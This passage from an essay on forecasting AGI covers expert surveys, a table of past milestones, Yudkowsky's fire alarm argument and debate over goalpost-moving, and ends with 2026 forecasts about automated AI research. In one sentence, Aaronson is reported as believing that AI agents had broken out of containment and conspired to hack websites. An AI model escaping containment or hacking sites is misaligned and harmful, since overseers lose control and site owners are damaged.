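This method addresses a weakness of the perception and control milestone, which is that nobody has shown how many other abilities depend on those two. But the arrows depend on the experts' understanding, which can be wrong. Wiblin writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that in October 2025, a common view in the industry was that AI could not do significant jobs without some major improvement, such as continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training. Two months later, programmers were delegating whole projects to AI agents, although as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning. An arrow from continual learning to useful agents would have been wrong, because the models had instead become reliable enough at each step to finish long tasks.

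### Forecasting small steps

Katja Grace's AI Impacts surveys include questions about many specific feats as well as human-level AI. Her 2016 survey illustrates why answers about human-level AI are unreliable. Researchers gave a 50% chance that within 44 years machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When she asked other researchers about every occupation instead, their answer was 121 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second answer should not have been so much later.

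Specific feats are easier to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates by which experts thought each feat was 50% likely with the dates when it happened. For example, the experts expected machines to group unfamiliar objects into classes by 2025, and Asterisk lists this as achieved in 2021. They expected machines to translate as well as a fluent amateur, and to handle telephone banking as well as a person, by 2027. Neither had happened when the comparison was published, but current language models almost certainly translate that well.

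Only a minority of the experts contacted answered the surveys. Grace repeated the first survey in 2022 with the same wording, and 17% replied, compared with 21% in 2016. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part before, so the average answer may have changed partly because different people answered.

These feats show whether experts tend to expect progress too early or too late. Nobody meant them as signs that AGI was five years away. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and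 18 months would have done well.

### The record so far

| Proposed by | When | Milestone | Reached? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various people | Before 1997 | A computer beats the world chess champion | 1997 | No AGI in 29 years |
| Various people | Before 2016 | A computer beats a top Go player | 2016 | No AGI in ten years |
| Nilsson | 2005 | AI can do about 80% of jobs | No | |
| Wozniak | About 2010 | A robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not reliably | |
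| Legg | 2011 | Many games from raw perception, with transfer | Much of the first half in 2015, transfer only in part | No AGI within five years of 2015 |
| Legg | 2011 | Proto-AGI by the end of 2019 | Probably 2023 to 2025 | Too soon to judge |
| Levesque | 2011 to 2013 | Reading like a ten-year-old | About 2023 | Proofs of major theorems within three years, but no AGI yet |
| Finin | 2011 to 2013 | An open-ended Turing test | Short versions only | |
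| Rohrer | 2011 to 2013 | A robot learns in unstructured surroundings | Partly, in 2025 | Too soon to judge, since he allowed 20 years |
| Survey respondents | 2016 and 2022 | Machines group unknown objects into classes | 2021 | No AGI in five years, but nobody had said there would be |
| Etzioni | 2020 | Self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate learning problems | Partly | Too soon to judge |
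| Cremer and Whittlestone | 2021 | Flexible memory | Not by 2025 | |

Every milestone in the table that machines reached before 2020 failed as a five-year warning. These failures are weaker evidence against the milestones than they seem, because a milestone can't succeed until AGI arrives. Until then, each milestone reached has either failed, because five years have passed, or is too recent to judge. A table drawn up before AGI will therefore show no successes, even if some of the milestones are excellent.

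Chess and Go programs became superhuman and AGI didn't follow within five years, so another win at a board game should carry little weight as a sign that AGI is near. The outcome is still open for Levesque's milestone, the proto-AGI and the robots that learn from experience, which all arrived within about two years of each other after decades in which none of them did. Levesque will have been right if AGI comes by 2028, and the five-year version of his claim will have failed if AGI hasn't come by 2030.

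### The fire alarm argument

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that no milestone could ever give people the signal they wanted that artificial general intelligence was near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups didn't react at all.

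Yudkowsky argues that people stay seated because they see the others acting calm and are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm gets people out even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody has to be embarrassed about leaving. He predicted that there would be plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but that nothing short of a running AGI would serve as an alarm.

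Yudkowsky argued partly from history that even the people closest to a breakthrough can badly misjudge how near it is, so those further away have little chance of judging it well. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky also thought that researchers estimate how long AGI would take with today's tools, which always makes it feel distant. He expected their work to feel difficult right up to the end, because experts are paid to work on problems that are still hard.

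He also described a conference panel that had agreed AGI was very far off. He asked its members to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said programs would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Programs were scoring between 50 and 60% at the time. One reached about 70% within months, and language models passed 90% in 2019, but putting away the dishes has proved much harder.

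Grace (2021) disputed the comparison with fire. She described a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. A person alone got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed put. She argued that real alarms often fail to make people act, and that society seldom has an alarm for any danger. In her account, concern usually grows as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. She tentatively accepted that fear of looking frightened slows this process, but not that it stops it. One reader replied that the lack of alarms for most dangers is hardly reassuring, since it means people have no reliable way to agree that it is time to act.

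Later events partly support both Grace and Yudkowsky. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement, listed by Wiblin, that calls for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. Grace would have expected them to act without waiting for an event that nobody could dispute. But experts who have all seen the same evidence still differ by more than a decade about when AGI will come, as Yudkowsky predicted.

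His argument is much stronger about agreement than about evidence. A sign can be informative without convincing everybody, and he treated AlphaGo as one himself, because it had persuaded him that existing methods would go further towards generality than he had thought. He denied that anyone could know how many years remained until AGI. He imagined watching a thousand Earths and counting how often AGI followed a Go champion's defeat within ten years. With only one Earth, nobody can measure a likelihood ratio for AlphaGo, so any figure is a judgement, as are the ratios in the invented examples about faces and speech. That is a reason to keep the ratios modest, but not to set them to one, which would mean the milestones were no evidence at all.

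### Do sceptics move the goalposts?

In 2009 Legg predicted that when AGI came, sceptics would deny it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks something similar is already happening. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he accuses sceptics of a "shell game" in which they dismiss whatever AI has just done as unsurprising and say they will reconsider when it does the next thing. He writes that twenty years ago he and his most sceptical colleagues would have named two warning signs: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026 he thought both had appeared. He says he was wrong about AI in 2006 and asks why others haven't changed their minds too.

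Aaronson's change of mind is admirable, but he is describing from memory what his colleagues would have said, and hindsight could easily have made his account fit later events more closely. They were also discussing when to start worrying about AI taking over, which is a different question from whether AGI is five years away. Aaronson mentions that he still unloads the dishwasher himself, which suggests that the milestone the panel member named has not yet been reached.

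The usual reply is that the old tests were poor proxies for general intelligence, and that people discovered this only when a machine passed them. Yudkowsky, who is not a sceptic about AGI, gives the best version of this reply. He argues that nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, because these can be solved with relatively little intelligence. When Deep Blue won, observers learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play championship chess without general methods.

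It can be reasonable to value a test less after a machine has passed it, if the reason lies in how the machine did it. Deep Blue's reliance on hand-made patterns is a good reason. But someone who examines each success only for reasons to discount it is moving the goalposts. The same scrutiny must also be able to make a success count for more. AlphaGo's methods, for example, were more general than Yudkowsky had expected, which made its victory stronger evidence than a win at a board game might seem.

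Another mistake is to ignore a milestone because it wasn't decisive. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 10% chance of being near, and machines then reach four milestones, each 1.5 times as probable if AGI is near as if it isn't. Any one of them alone would raise the forecast to only about 14%. If they are independent, all four together multiply the odds by about 5 and raise it to 36%. A sceptic who dismisses each in turn will still be at 10%. The forecast should be somewhere between 10% and 36%, because many successes rely on the same chips and training methods and so aren't fully independent.

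Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake. Those who counted Gato as the proto-AGI overlooked that it couldn't hear, and anyone who took DQN as a sign that AGI was near should have trusted such signs less when 2020 passed without AGI. Both mistakes would be harder to make if people wrote down the test in advance, with a date and a definition of success. Legg did so in 2011, so we can tell that his prediction was off by several years.

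### What forecasters cite now

Perception and control play little part in the arguments that change forecasts today. Patel (2026), a prominent podcaster, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

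By Patel's account, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any problems from a high-school mathematics competition in 2024, and could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. He says that in 2026 they solved open research problems and then, in 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel answers that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without those abilities. He thinks AI research depends on them even less, because companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why.

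He also cites direct evidence from AI companies. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI helped with research. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer, although this measures usage rather than results.

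The comparison between mathematics and AI research is the weakest step in the argument. A computer can check a proof quickly and with certainty, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks on expensive chips and give an ambiguous result. Wiblin makes a related point about METR's best-known graph, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human professional. That length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterwards. But the tasks are well-defined problems in software, security and machine learning, where feedback is plentiful. Even among tasks of a length that models complete half the time, there are about a third that they fail on every attempt. Programming is also only one part of AI research, and the messier parts could lag by many years.

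In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that the models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive, and says it is totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. His forecast depends on automated research removing such weaknesses.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation from 27 November, Patel (2026) spoke to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about whether automating AI research would soon remove the weaknesses of current systems. They discussed a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress accelerates enormously without extra chips. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years and said the evidence didn't justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo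 put it above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research during 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then soon disappear.

| Forecaster | Forecast made in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legg | About 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI in two to three years |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
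| Kokotajlo | Over 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Erdil | About 20% for the same, with even odds of full automation by 2040 |

Four of the five expect AGI, or something beyond it, within five years. They are not a random sample, since Legg, Hassabis and Erdil all work at Google DeepMind and people who expect little from AI are rarely invited to discuss it. Todd's rule is that what company leaders predict can take up to three times as long as they say, which would stretch Hassabis's two to three years to as many as nine. But the rule is based on predictions about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it holds over longer periods.

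Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. Beating any Steam game would come very close to the milestone Legg gave Kruel in 2011, and folding laundry at that speed would overcome one of the most obvious failures of today's models. Erdil thinks both could happen next year and full automation could still be more than a decade away.
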